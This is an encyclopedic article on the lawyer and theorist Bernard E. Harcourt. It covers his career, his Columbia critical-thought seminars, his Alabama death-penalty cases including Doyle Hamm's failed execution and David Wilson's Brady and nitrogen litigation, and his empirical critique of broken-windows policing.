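# Bernard E. Harcourt: death-penalty lawyer, legal scholar and critical theorist

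## Who is Bernard Harcourt, and where has he studied and taught?

Bernard E. Harcourt (born 1963) is an American lawyer and political theorist. Since 1990 he has defended people on death row in Alabama, and since 2014 he has taught at Columbia University in New York. He also holds a chair at the École des hautes études en sciences sociales (EHESS), a social sciences graduate school in Paris. His books deal mostly with punishment, policing and surveillance, and he has edited several volumes of lectures by the French philosopher Michel Foucault.

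A capital defense lawyer tries to save clients from execution, which in practice often means asking for life imprisonment without parole. Harcourt discussed the limits of that aim with Gilman (2021) in *Against the Punitive Society*, an interview for a Columbia student magazine. He said that, having attended an execution, he thinks anything short of one is better. But someone who looks at American punishment as a whole will find it harder to be satisfied with what he called "a living death sentence". Harcourt uses political theory to ask why the country punishes so heavily, a question that a court has no reason to consider when it hears one prisoner's appeal.

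### Critical theory and Foucault

Harcourt practices critical theory, a tradition of social thought that examines how power and accepted ideas sustain each other, with the aim of changing society. In its narrow sense, the term refers to the Frankfurt School, the German thinkers around Max Horkheimer, Theodor Adorno and Herbert Marcuse who reworked Marx from the 1930s on. Harcourt uses the term more broadly. In Columbia Law School's *Columbia Center for Contemporary Critical Thought Launches* (2014), he describes critical thought as a "logic of suspicion" that takes apart common beliefs by showing how people constructed them over time. The announcement lists Nietzsche, Freud, Marx and Foucault among the philosophers who embraced this approach.

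Foucault (1926–1984) wrote histories of the asylum, the prison and sexuality, in which he argued that what a society accepts as knowledge about people, such as a psychiatric diagnosis, develops together with its ways of controlling them. His method, genealogy, came out of a dispute about history. Hegel had presented history as a rational process with a direction, and Nietzsche attacked that view and stressed the role of chance. Harcourt (2026) tells his students in *Seminar on Contemporary Critical Thought* that Foucault developed his own approach by engaging with both. A genealogist starts from something that looks natural, such as the prison sentence, and traces the accidents and struggles that produced it, which shows the reader that it could have been otherwise.

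A belief with a disreputable past may still be true. Harcourt's 2014 description of the critical task allows for this, since it includes challenging the "empirical foundations" of established truths. He has also used data as well as history in his work on policing and prisons.

Of Foucault's books, *Discipline and Punish* (1975) bears most directly on Harcourt's legal work. It opens with the public torture and execution of Robert-François Damiens, who had tried to kill Louis XV, followed by a timetable from a nineteenth-century house for young prisoners that fixes the hours for rising, work, prayer and sleep. In his abstract for Oxford Law Faculty's *2017 Roger Hood Lecture* (2017), Harcourt wrote that the timetable mirrors life on death row today far more than the torture does.

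### Princeton, Harvard and Montgomery

Harcourt grew up in New York City and went to its French lycée. He earned a bachelor's degree from Princeton in 1984, a law degree from Harvard in 1989 and a Harvard doctorate in 2000, according to Columbia Law School's *Bernard E. Harcourt*. He studied political science at Princeton, where he was "very active against the arms race", as he told Lee and Shapiro (2019) in *Professor Bernard E. Harcourt Is at the Center of Columbia’s Focus*. After law school he clerked for Judge Charles S. Haight Jr. of the federal trial court in Manhattan. Clerks do legal research for a judge and help draft opinions, and a clerkship often leads to a well-paid job at a law firm.

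Harcourt instead went to Montgomery, Alabama, where he stayed for several years. He joined Bryan Stevenson, a lawyer whose project for condemned prisoners later became the Equal Justice Initiative. An older Columbia Law School profile with the same title dates his death-row work from 1990. According to a notice for *The second annual Darrow K. Soll Memorial Criminal Law and Justice Lecture* (2009), he represented prisoners there on direct appeal, in state post-conviction review, in federal habeas corpus and at retrial.

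Accounts of Harcourt's cases often refer to direct appeal and state post-conviction review. On direct appeal, judges in the state's higher courts review the trial record for legal mistakes, such as a wrong instruction to the jury, and take no new evidence. If the appeal fails, the prisoner can ask for state post-conviction review, normally in the court that held the trial. There the defense can present facts missing from the trial record, such as evidence that the trial lawyer never looked into the client's childhood or that the prosecutor hid a witness's statement. The US Constitution guarantees a poor defendant a lawyer at trial and on the first appeal but gives no general right to one at this later stage, so many prisoners depend on volunteers.

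The last stage is federal habeas corpus, in which a prisoner whose state appeals have failed asks a federal court to review whether the state is holding the prisoner in violation of federal law. The federal court does not retry the case. Under a 1996 statute, it must usually let a state court's ruling on a claim stand unless the ruling was unreasonable, which is harder to show than that it was wrong. A prisoner who loses needs special permission to appeal, called a certificate of appealability. Columbia Law School (2014) reported that by May 2014 Harcourt had won one for a man who had then spent 26 years on death row. If a court at any stage throws out the conviction or sentence, the state can usually try again, and the defense lawyer must then argue the case before a new jury.

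### From Tucson to New York

Harcourt began teaching law before he had finished his doctorate in political science. According to the 2009 lecture notice, he joined the University of Arizona's law college in Tucson in January 1998 and taught there through 2001. Columbia's 2014 announcement confirms the Arizona post but not the years. He kept his Alabama clients throughout and charged them no fee.

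In January 2003 he moved to the University of Chicago, where he held a joint appointment in law and political science. He received the Julius Kreeger professorship in 2007, directed the Center for Studies in Criminal Justice, and founded a journal, *Carceral Notebooks*. In the autumn of 2010 he succeeded Lisa Wedeen as chair of the political science department, according to University of Chicago Magazine's *Divisional news*. The post was unusual for someone still filing death-penalty appeals, and suggests that political scientists took him seriously. The books on policing and prediction that made his name date from his years at Arizona and Chicago.

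He taught in France for years as a visitor, at Paris X–Nanterre, Paris Sud, Aix-Marseille III and EHESS, before EHESS elected him to a chair in the academic year 2013–14. His title is *directeur d'études*, roughly a full professor, and Bernard E. Harcourt's *Bio* gives the chair's field as philosophy and epistemology (the theory of knowledge). In the United States he has been a visitor at Harvard and New York University, and he spent 2016–17 at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton.

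Harcourt also came to Columbia first as a visitor, in 2013–14, when he taught criminal law and a course called Liberal Democracies in an Age of Security. He joined the faculty on July 1, 2014, as Isidor and Seville Sulzbacher Professor of Law. He is now Corliss Lamont Professor of Law and Civil Liberties, a chair named after a philosopher and civil-liberties campaigner. His title changed between March 2021, when Gilman's interview still used the Sulzbacher title, and January 2026, when his seminar syllabus used the new one.

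### The Columbia Center for Contemporary Critical Thought

Harcourt launched this center in his first autumn at Columbia, as a joint project of the Law School and the Faculty of Arts and Sciences. The opening program emphasized Foucault and surveillance. For the first week-long seminar, in November 2014, he invited François Ewald, Foucault's main assistant from 1976 to 1984. He also planned a course on spectacle and surveillance with W. J. T. Mitchell of Chicago. From the start, he intended students to also work on lawsuits and policy, especially on capital punishment and life imprisonment without parole.

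The stated purpose of the Columbia Center for Contemporary Critical Thought has changed since then. In 2014 Harcourt spoke of supporting "critical reexamination of the received wisdom of our time". The mission statement on the center's home page now adds "to achieve a critical praxis for our future", where praxis means political action informed by theory. Harcourt had already come close to this wording in 2019, when he told Lee and Shapiro that he wanted "to bring the best critical thinking to bear on our problems of justice" and to find out how people can change the world, which he admitted was a big ambition.

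Harcourt is the founding director of the Initiative for a Just Society, the practical arm of the Columbia Center for Contemporary Critical Thought, which works through litigation and public policy. The center's *Seminars* web page lists this work: two Alabama death-penalty cases, a Guantánamo case, lawsuits over policing, and the defense of people who protested against oil pipelines at Standing Rock and along Line 3. The page also has a heading for protests at Columbia. Harcourt told Gilman that he had represented Columbia students involved in a divestment campaign and, before that, graduate students whom police had arrested at Occupy Chicago. He has also represented, without pay, a Syrian medical resident whom the first Trump administration's travel ban had kept out of the country.

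### The 13/13 seminars

The center's most public activity is a yearly series called 13/13, named after its thirteen annual sessions. The sessions are free and open to the public, and people can watch some of them online. Harcourt chooses a new theme each year, and his 2026 syllabus covers them all.

| Academic year | Series | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–16 | Foucault 13/13 | Foucault's lectures at the Collège de France |
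| 2016–17 | Nietzsche 13/13 | Critical readings of Nietzsche |
| 2017–18 | Uprising 13/13 | Forms of uprising |
| 2018–19 | Praxis 13/13 | How critical theory relates to political action |
| 2019–20 | Critique 13/13 | The basic texts of critical theory |
| 2020–21 | Abolition Democracy 13/13 | The history, theory and future of abolition |
| 2021–22 | Revolution 13/13 | Thinkers whose ideas and manifestos set off revolutions |
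| 2022–23 | Utopia 13/13 | Experiments and models for reorganizing society |
| 2023–24 | Coöperism 13/13 | Experiments in cooperation |
| 2024–25 | Marx 13/13 | The writings of Karl Marx |
| 2025–26 | Hegel 13/13 | Thinkers who argued with Hegel |

Some of the themes are close to those of his own books. The Praxis year came shortly before *Critique & Praxis* (2020), and the Coöperism year directly followed *Cooperation* (2023). Coöperism is his name for an economy and social life built around cooperatives, mutual aid and similar bodies.

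The Hegel series illustrates the format. Harcourt explained its purpose in *Welcome to Hegel 13/13!* (2025), which begins with Lenin taking notes on Hegel's logic in a Bern library in 1914, after war had broken out and the workers' parties of Western Europe had turned nationalist. Harcourt cites the scholar Kevin Anderson for the view that these months shaped Lenin's politics in 1917. He also lists many others who developed their own positions by arguing with Hegel, from Marx to Frantz Fanon and Judith Butler. His seminar is meant to do the same, thinking "against and beyond" Hegel to find answers to the far right. The history shows that this exercise has been fertile, and Harcourt hopes it will be again.

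In the spring of 2026 the New York sessions ran on Wednesday evenings for two and a half hours, with a guest or two and an audience. Graduate students enrolled for credit sat at the seminar table and prepared with Harcourt in closed sessions beforehand. The schedule had eight public sessions. Seyla Benhabib discussed Marcuse's first book on Hegel, which she had translated into English. For Cornel West's session, the students read Hegel on world history, then Nietzsche's attack on it in his essay on the use and abuse of history, then Foucault's essay "Nietzsche, Genealogy, History". Gayatri Chakravorty Spivak discussed Marx, Butler discussed their own long engagement with Hegel, and Susan Buck-Morss compared the moment of Hegel's *Phenomenology of Spirit* with the present. Bruno Bosteels covered Alain Badiou and Mao. Two more sessions, on Gilles Deleuze and Adorno, were scheduled for Paris,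 where a parallel seminar runs at EHESS.

Most of the reading was about Hegel, whom Harcourt considers difficult. He reassured the students that Simone de Beauvoir had already passed France's top examination in philosophy when she opened the *Phenomenology* in 1940 and reported that she understood "practically nothing". Students taking the course for two credits had to write a paper of fifteen to twenty pages on someone who confronted Hegel and arrived at a new political practice. They could use artificial intelligence for the paper only to translate or to transcribe dictation. Harcourt's syllabus forbids students to let AI think for them, and he believes they will be better prepared for the real world without it.

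The Hegel project is planned to last several years. Columbia Law School's *Hegel 13/13 with Homi Bhabha* lists a further session with Bhabha, a literary theorist, for September 17, 2026.

### Undergraduates and the Holder Initiative

In 2017 Harcourt also took over the Eric H. Holder Jr. Initiative for Civil and Political Rights at Columbia College, the university's main undergraduate school. Holder, a Columbia graduate, is a former US attorney general. All students at the college take the Core Curriculum, a set of courses on great books, and Harcourt wanted to connect those books to current disputes over immigration, imprisonment and voting. In 2019 he was planning a special concentration in justice studies, where students could apply what they had read in the Core, such as Plato's *Republic* or W. E. B. Du Bois. He taught an introductory undergraduate course, Power, Rights, and Social Change.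 He and Farah Griffin were also co-chairing a faculty task force to connect the more than thirty bodies at Columbia that worked on justice and democracy.

Harcourt has admitted that his teaching does not always match his theory. Columbia Law School requires professors to grade on a curve, which sets the distribution of grades in advance. He told Gilman that the curve is "a piece of the punitive society" and violates his beliefs about knowledge, and that he probably does not fight it enough.

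Harcourt still appears to run the Eric H. Holder Jr. Initiative. Its profile *Bernard E. Harcourt*, which is recent enough to mention his 2024 edition of Foucault's lectures on Nietzsche, lists him as executive director.

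## What has he done for people on death row?

Harcourt began death-penalty work in 1989, before he had a law degree. While at Harvard, he worked for the Southern Center for Human Rights, an Atlanta organization that defends people facing execution. Its head, Stephen Bright, became his mentor. The next year, Harcourt joined Bryan Stevenson, who had also worked at the center, in Montgomery, according to Columbia Law School's *Professor Bernard Harcourt Honored by New York City Bar Association*.

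The best-known client of Stevenson's office was Walter McMillian, whom Alabama sentenced to death for a murder he did not commit and released in 1993. Columbia Law School credits both Harcourt and Stevenson with the exoneration. But Stevenson, who told the story in his book *Just Mercy*, was McMillian's lead lawyer, and Harcourt was a young colleague. A photograph published by the Columbia Center for Contemporary Critical Thought shows Harcourt with both men on the day of the release. It is safest to say that Harcourt worked at the office that freed McMillian.

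### Doyle Hamm and the "proposed" opinion

Harcourt's longest case was Doyle Hamm's. They met in 1990 at an Alabama prison, and Harcourt remained his lawyer until Hamm died. "I told him I'd stick with him," Harcourt said to Gonnerman (2016) in *The Long Defense of the Alabama Death-Row Prisoner Doyle Lee Hamm*.

On the night of January 24, 1987, a robber shot Patrick Cunningham, the night clerk at a motel in Cullman, once in the temple. About $410 was missing. Police found a couple, Regina and Douglas Roden, in the car used for the robbery. According to a case history from Columbia Law School, the Rodens first said that Hamm had kidnapped them. They later said they had been unwitting accomplices, and testified against him in exchange for lesser charges. Hamm confessed after a long interrogation. Harcourt wanted a court to replace Hamm's death sentence with life without parole, and did not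 set out to prove him innocent.

His case rested on the sentencing hearing. A jury choosing between death and life has to consider mitigating evidence, meaning facts about the defendant's life or mind that may favor mercy. Hamm's trial lawyers called two witnesses, who testified for less than 19 minutes in all, and the jury voted 11 to 1 for death the same afternoon.

In the early 1990s Harcourt and an investigator, Gaye Nease, gathered hundreds of pages the jury never saw. In fifth grade Hamm had read at a first-grade level. He had a history of seizures and head injuries, and a psychologist thought he probably had brain damage. Harcourt also looked into a 1977 robbery conviction that prosecutors had used against Hamm at sentencing. The supposed victim now said there had been no robbery. The lawyer who had coached Hamm through his guilty plea admitted he had never investigated, because he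 was "too busy and overworked".

After Harcourt asked for a postponement in 1998, the state judge assigned Hamm another lawyer, who presented the new evidence and lost. On Friday, December 3, 1999, the Alabama attorney general's office sent the judge an 89-page draft ruling titled "Proposed Memorandum Opinion". He signed it the following Monday without changing anything, leaving the word "Proposed" in the title.

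Harcourt took up the appeal again and eventually centered it on this ruling. He argued that by deferring to it, the federal judges were in effect deferring to the prosecution. The state's lawyers replied that Hamm had not shown any error in the ruling, regardless of who wrote it.

Judges all over the country sign short orders that lawyers have drafted, as Cohen notes in *The Death Penalty Case Where Prosecutors Wrote the Judge's 'Opinion'*. But an 89-page assessment of evidence is different, because higher courts defer to it on the assumption that a judge has weighed both sides. Here there was little sign that the judge had. During oral argument, Adalberto Jordan, a federal appeals judge, asked the state's lawyers whether they would object if a judge had signed 89 pages from the defense. He and two colleagues still ruled against Hamm. The practice was common in Alabama. Cohen cites a 2003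 study of 20 recent capital cases, which found that judges had denied relief in 17 of them in orders written entirely by prosecutors.

In a comment the Columbia center published in *Death Penalty Litigation*, Harcourt called the case typical of capital punishment, where courts fight over procedure and "never get to the merits". The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and Alabama could set an execution date.

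### The failed execution

By then Hamm had cancer, and Harcourt turned to how the state would execute him. Lethal injection depends on finding a vein. In September 2017 Harcourt brought Mark Heath, an anesthesiologist who teaches at Columbia, to examine Hamm. The prison did not let Heath bring his medical equipment, so he used Harcourt's tie as a tourniquet. He found no usable veins in Hamm's arms or legs. An execution team could try to reach a deeper vein, but abnormal lymph nodes would make that harder, and Heath concluded that the state was not equipped to do it.

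A doctor for the state disagreed, as Segura (2018) reported in *Another Failed Execution*. State officials also insisted the cancer was in remission. Harcourt proposed that Hamm take the lethal drugs by mouth, which the state's execution protocol did not allow, but a judge told the prison system not to use Hamm's arms for the injection.

On February 22, 2018, the Supreme Court briefly halted Hamm's execution, then allowed it. Harcourt waited outside the execution chamber in a prison van with Hamm's brother Danny, both without phones. Inside, two people pushed needles into Hamm's legs and ankles, and others then tried to reach a vein through his groin. Segura says the attempt lasted two and a half hours. Roberts (2021), in a *New York Times* obituary of Hamm, says it lasted nearly three and reports at least 11 punctures. The team gave up at 11:27 p.m., about half an hour before the death warrant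 expired. The head of Alabama's prisons told reporters, "I wouldn't necessarily characterize what we had tonight as a problem."

Heath examined Hamm again three days later. Harcourt then wrote that the team had almost certainly punctured Hamm's bladder, since he had passed blood the day after the execution attempt. Harcourt asked for the sheets and clothing from the execution chamber, which might have helped to confirm the defense's account, but the federal court and the prison warden refused.

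Harcourt sued, calling the attempt to execute Hamm cruel and unusual punishment, and warned that he would fight a second attempt as double jeopardy (punishing someone twice for one crime). On March 26, 2018, he and the state signed a confidential agreement that ended all of Hamm's lawsuits, according to Columbia Law School's *Bernard Harcourt and the State of Alabama Settle* (2018). Several Columbia students helped him negotiate it. Harcourt later told the columnist Roger Cohen that the state had agreed not to seek another execution date. He believed that Cohen's columns in the *New York Times* had forced the attorney general to settle.

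Hamm died in prison of complications of his cancer on November 28, 2021, at 64. No court had granted what Harcourt had sought for him since the early 1990s, but Harcourt won it through an agreement with the state. The long appeals had kept Hamm alive, and a botched execution then gave the state a reason to bargain.

### Phillip Tomlin

Harcourt has also represented Phillip Wayne Tomlin for three decades. Tomlin's last jury unanimously recommended life without parole for a double murder, but the trial judge overrode the jury and sentenced him to death, as Alabama law then allowed. In 2003 the Alabama Supreme Court ordered the judge to follow the jury's recommendation (*Ex parte Tomlin*), and Tomlin is now serving life without parole. Alabama ended such overrides in 2017, but only for new cases.

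### David Wilson and the Brady rule

Unlike Hamm's case, Harcourt's current death-row case raises the question of whether prosecutors hid evidence about who did the killing. In 2004 someone beat Dewey Walker to death during a burglary of his home in Dothan, in southeastern Alabama. According to Verdict's *Alabama Should Not Be Allowed to Carry Out Another Nitrogen Hypoxia Execution* (2024), prosecutors argued that Walker had resisted when David Wilson and three others tried to take his van and his coin collection. A state court sentenced Wilson to death in December 2007.

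Harcourt joined the case in November 2019, when it was already in federal habeas corpus proceedings. From the start he concentrated on a handwritten letter, dated August 10, 2004, that police had attributed to one of the other defendants, Kittie Corley. Earlier lawyers had asked for it more than ten times, according to the Columbia center's page *David Wilson vs. John Q. Hamm*. In March 2023 Judge Keith Watkins ordered the state to hand it over. On the front, the writer describes hitting Walker with a baseball bat "till he fell". Harcourt had to go back to court to get the other side of the sheet, which he received that June. There the writer describes her involvement in the murder of another man, C. J. Hatfield.

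Harcourt's main claim rests on *Brady v. Maryland*, the 1963 case in which the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must disclose evidence favorable to the defense. A prisoner who relies on Brady must show that the state failed to disclose such evidence and that there is a reasonable probability it would have changed the verdict or the sentence. John Brady had admitted taking part in a robbery but said that his companion did the killing, and prosecutors had withheld the companion's statement admitting it. Brady got a new hearing on his punishment only. A confession by Corley might likewise save Wilson's life even if a court leaves his conviction in place. Harcourt wants more than a new sentence, and argues that Wilson is innocent of capital murder.

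The state has two answers. First, it says that it gave the trial lawyers a police report mentioning the letter, and that this was enough. Harcourt replies that no court has found that those lawyers received or read the report. He also says the report left out many of the details that incriminate Corley and did not mention her part in the Hatfield murder.

The state also argues that the letter is a forgery. *Petitioner’s Reply Brief Re. Renewed Fifth Motion for Brady Discovery* (2026) traces how this position developed. In 2019 the state's lawyers told the US Supreme Court that the authorship was "not in dispute". After they had to produce the letter in 2023, they filed a sworn statement in which Corley denied writing it. In December 2025 they named Joan Vroblick as the forger. She had been in jail with Corley and had convictions for escape and passing a bad check. They suggested that she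 might have learned the details by eavesdropping. Harcourt believes that Corley probably lied in her statement. He had also accused the state's lawyers of arranging for her to lie, but he withdrew that accusation and called it "impetuous and hasty".

Harcourt has considerable support for his position on who wrote the letter. Judge Watkins found that prosecutors had investigated it before the trial and concluded that Corley wrote it. Harcourt also argues that a false confession can fall under the Brady rule if it would have led the defense to useful evidence. The Alabama Attorney General's *Answer to Wilson’s First Amended Petition* (2025) denies that the state is holding Wilson unlawfully.

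### The 2026 documents

On April 6, 2026, the federal court ordered the state to search specified police files and to hand over all the writings police had taken from Corley's cell. The state gave Harcourt those writings two days later. On May 20 it sent several recordings and a 474-page file that included the writings, interrogation transcripts and investigative reports. In *Petitioner's Reply to Respondent's Response to Discovery Order* (2026), Harcourt counts 17 new pieces of evidence, and their value varies a good deal.

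The most important is a note from Vroblick to Corley, dated five days before the disputed letter. Vroblick offers to find Corley a free lawyer and tells her to write down "the whole story", which she says Corley has already told her. Harcourt says the state's lawyers had reviewed this note by 2023 but did not mention it when they raised the eavesdropping theory two years later. The note makes eavesdropping an unlikely source for the details. But if Vroblick already knew the story, she could have written the letter herself, so the note does not prove that Corley wrote it.

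Other accounts connect Corley with the gun from the Hatfield murder. Heather Brown, a suspect's girlfriend, told police that Corley kept it in a lockbox, and another witness had heard that he hid it. According to an undated police summary, John Parmer, who pleaded guilty to manslaughter in Hatfield's death, said "a friend named Corley" drove him to the scene. Because none of these accounts is about Walker, they help Wilson mainly by supporting what is on the back of the letter, which makes the front more believable.

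Harcourt also relies on a poem to the grim reaper and notes on the Book of Revelation, both in Corley's handwriting. He thinks they support Wilson's statement to police that Corley was in "some weird cult thing". The writings are weak evidence, because plenty of people write morbid poems or study Revelation in jail, and neither activity shows who struck Walker.

On July 20 Harcourt asked the court to make the state search the files of four more police agencies and produce missing interrogations. He also wants to see two district attorneys' files or have the judge review them privately. If interrogations of three men connected with the Hatfield case are not found, he wants to question the men under oath. He plans to amend Wilson's petition once he has this material. When he filed the motion, the court had not decided whether the state had broken the Brady rule.

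### The challenge to nitrogen

In a separate lawsuit, Harcourt is trying to stop Alabama from executing Wilson with nitrogen. Prison staff would strap a mask to his face and run pure nitrogen into it until he died from lack of oxygen. Alabama added this method in 2018 and gave prisoners already on death row thirty days to choose it over lethal injection. Wilson chose it, but reserved the right to challenge whatever procedure the state adopted.

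Alabama first used nitrogen to execute a prisoner, Kenneth Smith, on January 25, 2024. *Condemned Alabama Prisoner Challenges Execution Nitrogen Hypoxia*, in Prison Legal News, notes that Smith had survived a failed lethal injection in 2022, four years after Hamm survived his. Harcourt sued on Wilson's behalf three weeks after Smith's death. State officials had promised that nitrogen would make Smith unconscious within seconds, but according to the complaint he writhed and gasped, and died after 22 minutes. Harcourt also argues that the method would be especially cruel to Wilson, who has damaged lungs and is autistic. Wilson is so sensitive to touch that he could not bear a cloth mask during the COVID-19 pandemic.

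The Supreme Court requires a prisoner who challenges an execution method to name a workable alternative that would cause less pain. A lawyer who opposes the death penalty therefore has to propose another way for the state to kill his client. Harcourt suggested lethal drugs that the prisoner swallows, as he had for Hamm, and cited a doctor who uses them for assisted dying in Oregon.

In a *Memorandum Opinion and Order* on March 12, 2025, Chief Judge Emily Marks of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Alabama refused to dismiss the suit. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a suit must assume that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so she had not yet found that nitrogen was cruel. She also denied Harcourt's request to start gathering evidence early.

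How long prisoners stay conscious matters a great deal, and until 2026 Harcourt had only witnesses' descriptions to rely on. In January 2026 the state said it had no data from the pulse oximeters, the devices that track a prisoner's blood oxygen and heart rate during an execution. Harcourt's team read the manual and found that the devices store readings automatically. In February the state's own lawyer and a technician inspected the devices and confirmed that they still held data from past executions. The state nevertheless planned to use the same devices at its next execution, on March 12, which could have overwritten the readings. In his *Expedited Motion to Compel Preservation of Pulse Oximeters* (2026), Harcourt asked the court to order the devices set aside and noted that replacements were easy to buy.

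The suit was then still at the evidence stage. In June, Marks ruled in the case of another prisoner, Jeffery Lee, that execution by nitrogen violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. Alabama asked the Supreme Court to lift her order so it could execute Lee on June 11. The justices refused 6 to 3, Alabama Public Radio reported in *What’s next for Alabama death row inmate* (2026). They gave no reasons, according to Bloomberg Government's *Alabama Fails in Supreme Court’s Newest Emergency Docket Test* (2026).

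Marks is also Wilson's judge, so the Lee ruling improves Wilson's prospects in the nitrogen suit. But even if he wins, Alabama could still execute him by lethal injection, and only the habeas case could remove his death sentence.

### Guantánamo, the travel ban and an award

In his Guantánamo case and his work for the Syrian doctor, Harcourt opposed the federal government rather than Alabama. Like death-penalty lawyers, Guantánamo lawyers often seek habeas corpus, which the Supreme Court ruled in 2008 is available to foreigners held there. The travel ban of January 2017 barred most citizens of Syria and six other mainly Muslim countries from entering the United States.

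On July 25, 2019, the New York City Bar Association gave Harcourt its Norman J. Redlich Capital Defense Distinguished Service Award, which honors a New York lawyer each year for a lifetime's commitment to death-penalty defense. Bright introduced him and praised his work for Tomlin and Hamm in particular. The same day, the US attorney general announced that the federal government would resume executions after a gap of sixteen years. Hamm and Tomlin were both still in prison when Harcourt told the audience that the people capital defense lawyers save rarely return to ordinary life.

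## What did he argue about policing, prediction and punishment?

While Harcourt was filing appeals for people on death row, his research dealt with arrests for minor offenses such as begging, drinking in public and jumping subway turnstiles. In 1982 the political scientist James Q. Wilson and the criminologist George Kelling had argued that such disorder leads to serious crime. In their account, an unrepaired broken window suggests that nobody is in charge. Residents become afraid and stay indoors or move away, and offenders move in.

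New York City put a version of this theory into practice in the 1990s, and misdemeanor arrests there rose from 133,446 in 1993 to 205,277 in 1996. In the first ten months of 2000, 235 police departments, most of them foreign, sent delegations to New York, according to Harcourt's *Policing Disorder*. But Harcourt objected in *Illusion of Order* (2001) that nobody had verified the theory, and he thought the existing data suggested it was false.

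### Skogan's neighborhoods

The main evidence for broken windows policing (strict policing of minor disorder, meant to prevent serious crime) came from Wesley Skogan, a political scientist at Northwestern University. Skogan combined about 13,000 interviews from 40 neighborhoods in six cities and found more robbery victims where residents reported more disorder. Harcourt (1998) reproduced this result from Skogan's public data in *Reflecting on the Subject*, an article he later revised for the book. One extra point on a three-point disorder scale was associated with an increase of about five percentage points in the share of residents who reported a robbery. Controlling for poverty, race and residential stability reduced the increase to 3.8 points.

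But the finding held only for robbery. Burglary and assault also rose with disorder until Harcourt controlled for the same three factors. Sexual assault and pocket-picking had no clear link to disorder even before he did so. Robbery figures existed for only 30 neighborhoods, and when Harcourt excluded five of them, all in Newark, the robbery link disappeared too. He also noted that Skogan's disorder score included drug dealing and gang activity, which many residents would already consider serious crime.

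Kelling, in *There Are No Cracks in the Broken Windows*, accused Harcourt of leaving out inconvenient neighborhoods, though he put the number at two. Braga, Schnell and Welsh (2024), in *Disorder policing to reduce crime*, also side with Skogan. They point out that dropping neighborhoods where the link was weak would have made the result stronger, so Harcourt had shown only that the data were sensitive to outliers. This objection to the robbery analysis is fair, but it does not affect the findings on burglary and assault, for which Harcourt dropped no neighborhoods. A result that depends on one city is also weak support for a national policy.

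Harcourt also objected to the idea of "the disorderly" as a type of person. Wilson and Kelling had described a Newark policeman who let drunks sit on stoops but not lie down, and let people drink on side streets but not at the main intersection. Foucault had argued that prisons produced "the delinquent" as a type, and Harcourt argued that this kind of policing also produces a class of people to watch and remove. Once the public accepts the category, he argued, cracking down seems obviously right even without evidence that it reduces crime, and people overlook harms such as a strip search and a night in jail over a trivial offense.

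### New York precincts and a housing experiment

In 2001 Kelling and William Sousa published a study of New York's police precincts from 1989 to 1998. They calculated that, on average, a precinct would have one fewer violent crime for about every 28 extra misdemeanor arrests. They would not share their data, so Harcourt and the economist Jens Ludwig assembled the same data themselves.

Harcourt and Ludwig (2006), in *Broken Windows*, argued that violence fell furthest in the precincts with the most misdemeanor arrests because of mean reversion, the tendency of unusually high numbers to fall back toward normal. In the late 1980s, crack cocaine had pushed up violence far more in the precincts where police later made the most arrests, and that violence fell as the crack trade shrank. When they controlled for each precinct's violent crime in 1989, the apparent effect of arrests shrank by about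 three-quarters. With further controls for poverty, population and police numbers, only a tenth of the effect remained, too little to distinguish from chance.

Harcourt and Ludwig's second test compared changes in arrests with changes in crime, and its results are less clear than they suggested. They wrote that it gave no evidence of crime falling as arrests rose. But three of the six versions in their table show a statistically significant link of that kind, although the version with all the controls shows practically none. Sousa, replying to Harcourt in City Journal, cites a 2007 study by Steven Messner and colleagues, who used similar methods and found that the new policing had played some part in the fall in homicide. Messner and his colleagues called the discrepancy with Harcourt and Ludwig "perplexing".

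Two other economists, Hope Corman and Naci Mocan, had found that robberies citywide fell when misdemeanor arrests rose. Harcourt and Ludwig jokingly answered with the "Broken Yankees Hypothesis," noting that New York's homicides also fell as the Yankees won more World Series. Their point was that many things changed in New York in the 1990s, and that crime also fell in cities that had not changed their policing.

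To distinguish causation from correlation, Harcourt and Ludwig used Moving to Opportunity, a federal experiment that began in 1994 in Baltimore, Boston, Chicago, Los Angeles and New York. About 4,600 poor families, nearly all from public housing, volunteered. A lottery gave some of them housing vouchers usable only in areas with a poverty rate of 10% or less. Others got ordinary vouchers, and a control group got none. The lottery mattered because families who choose to leave a disorderly area may differ from those who stay. Among families with children who were 15 to 20 at the end of 2001, 44% of those with restricted vouchers and 57% of those with ordinary ones used them to move.

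Families with vouchers ended up, on average, in places with less graffiti, public drinking and violent crime. Harcourt and Ludwig compared arrest records for 9,133 young people and adults about five years after the lottery. The control group averaged 1.12 arrests per person, and the group with restricted vouchers averaged 0.03 more, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Women and girls in the voucher group had slightly fewer arrests than those in the control group. Men and boys had more arrests overall, and about a quarter more for property crime.

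Harcourt and Ludwig acknowledged that the experiment could not isolate the effect of disorder, because the families had moved to places that were richer as well as more orderly. It also followed people, whereas Wilson and Kelling's theory is largely about places. If cleaning up a street brings frightened residents back outdoors and keeps offenders away, the street can become safer even if nobody who moves there behaves differently. The experiment is good evidence that a more orderly neighborhood does not by itself make people commit fewer crimes, but it did not test whether cleaning up a neighborhood makes it safer.

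### Later evidence on disorder

Kelling argued in *Don't Blame My 'Broken Windows' Theory For Poor Policing* (2015) that people had misunderstood his idea. Harcourt responded in HuffPost's *Broken-Windows Policing Is a High-Arrest Program* that Kelling himself had measured broken windows policing by counting misdemeanor arrests. Sousa replied that arrests were only a stand-in, the best figure available over ten years, and that the 2001 report had found officers usually handled minor offenses informally. Kelling and Sousa's observations support them on this point, but many cities adopted the arrest-heavy version that Harcourt attacked.

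Later research has helped separate the two approaches. Braga and colleagues reviewed 59 tests of disorder policing and found that it reduced crime overall. It worked best when police joined with residents and other agencies to fix specific problems in small high-crime areas. Aggressive arrests and stops for minor offenses produced no significant reduction. The International Association of Chiefs of Police now passes this conclusion on to its members in *Fixing the Right Broken Windows*.

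In *Prosecutorial Reform and Local Crime Rates*, Agan, Doleac and colleagues (2026) also found that electing reform-minded prosecutors, many of whom reduced penalties for low-level offenses, had no clear effect on reported crime. So Harcourt was probably right that mass arrests for minor offenses do little to prevent serious crime. But the success of problem-solving suggests that reducing disorder can help, which he and Ludwig had doubted.

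*Language of the Gun* (2006) is based on interviews with 30 young men at a youth correctional facility in Arizona. Harcourt showed them pictures of guns and asked what came to mind. He used the interviews to argue that social scientists make ethical choices when they interpret data and should be open about those choices.

### Against Prediction

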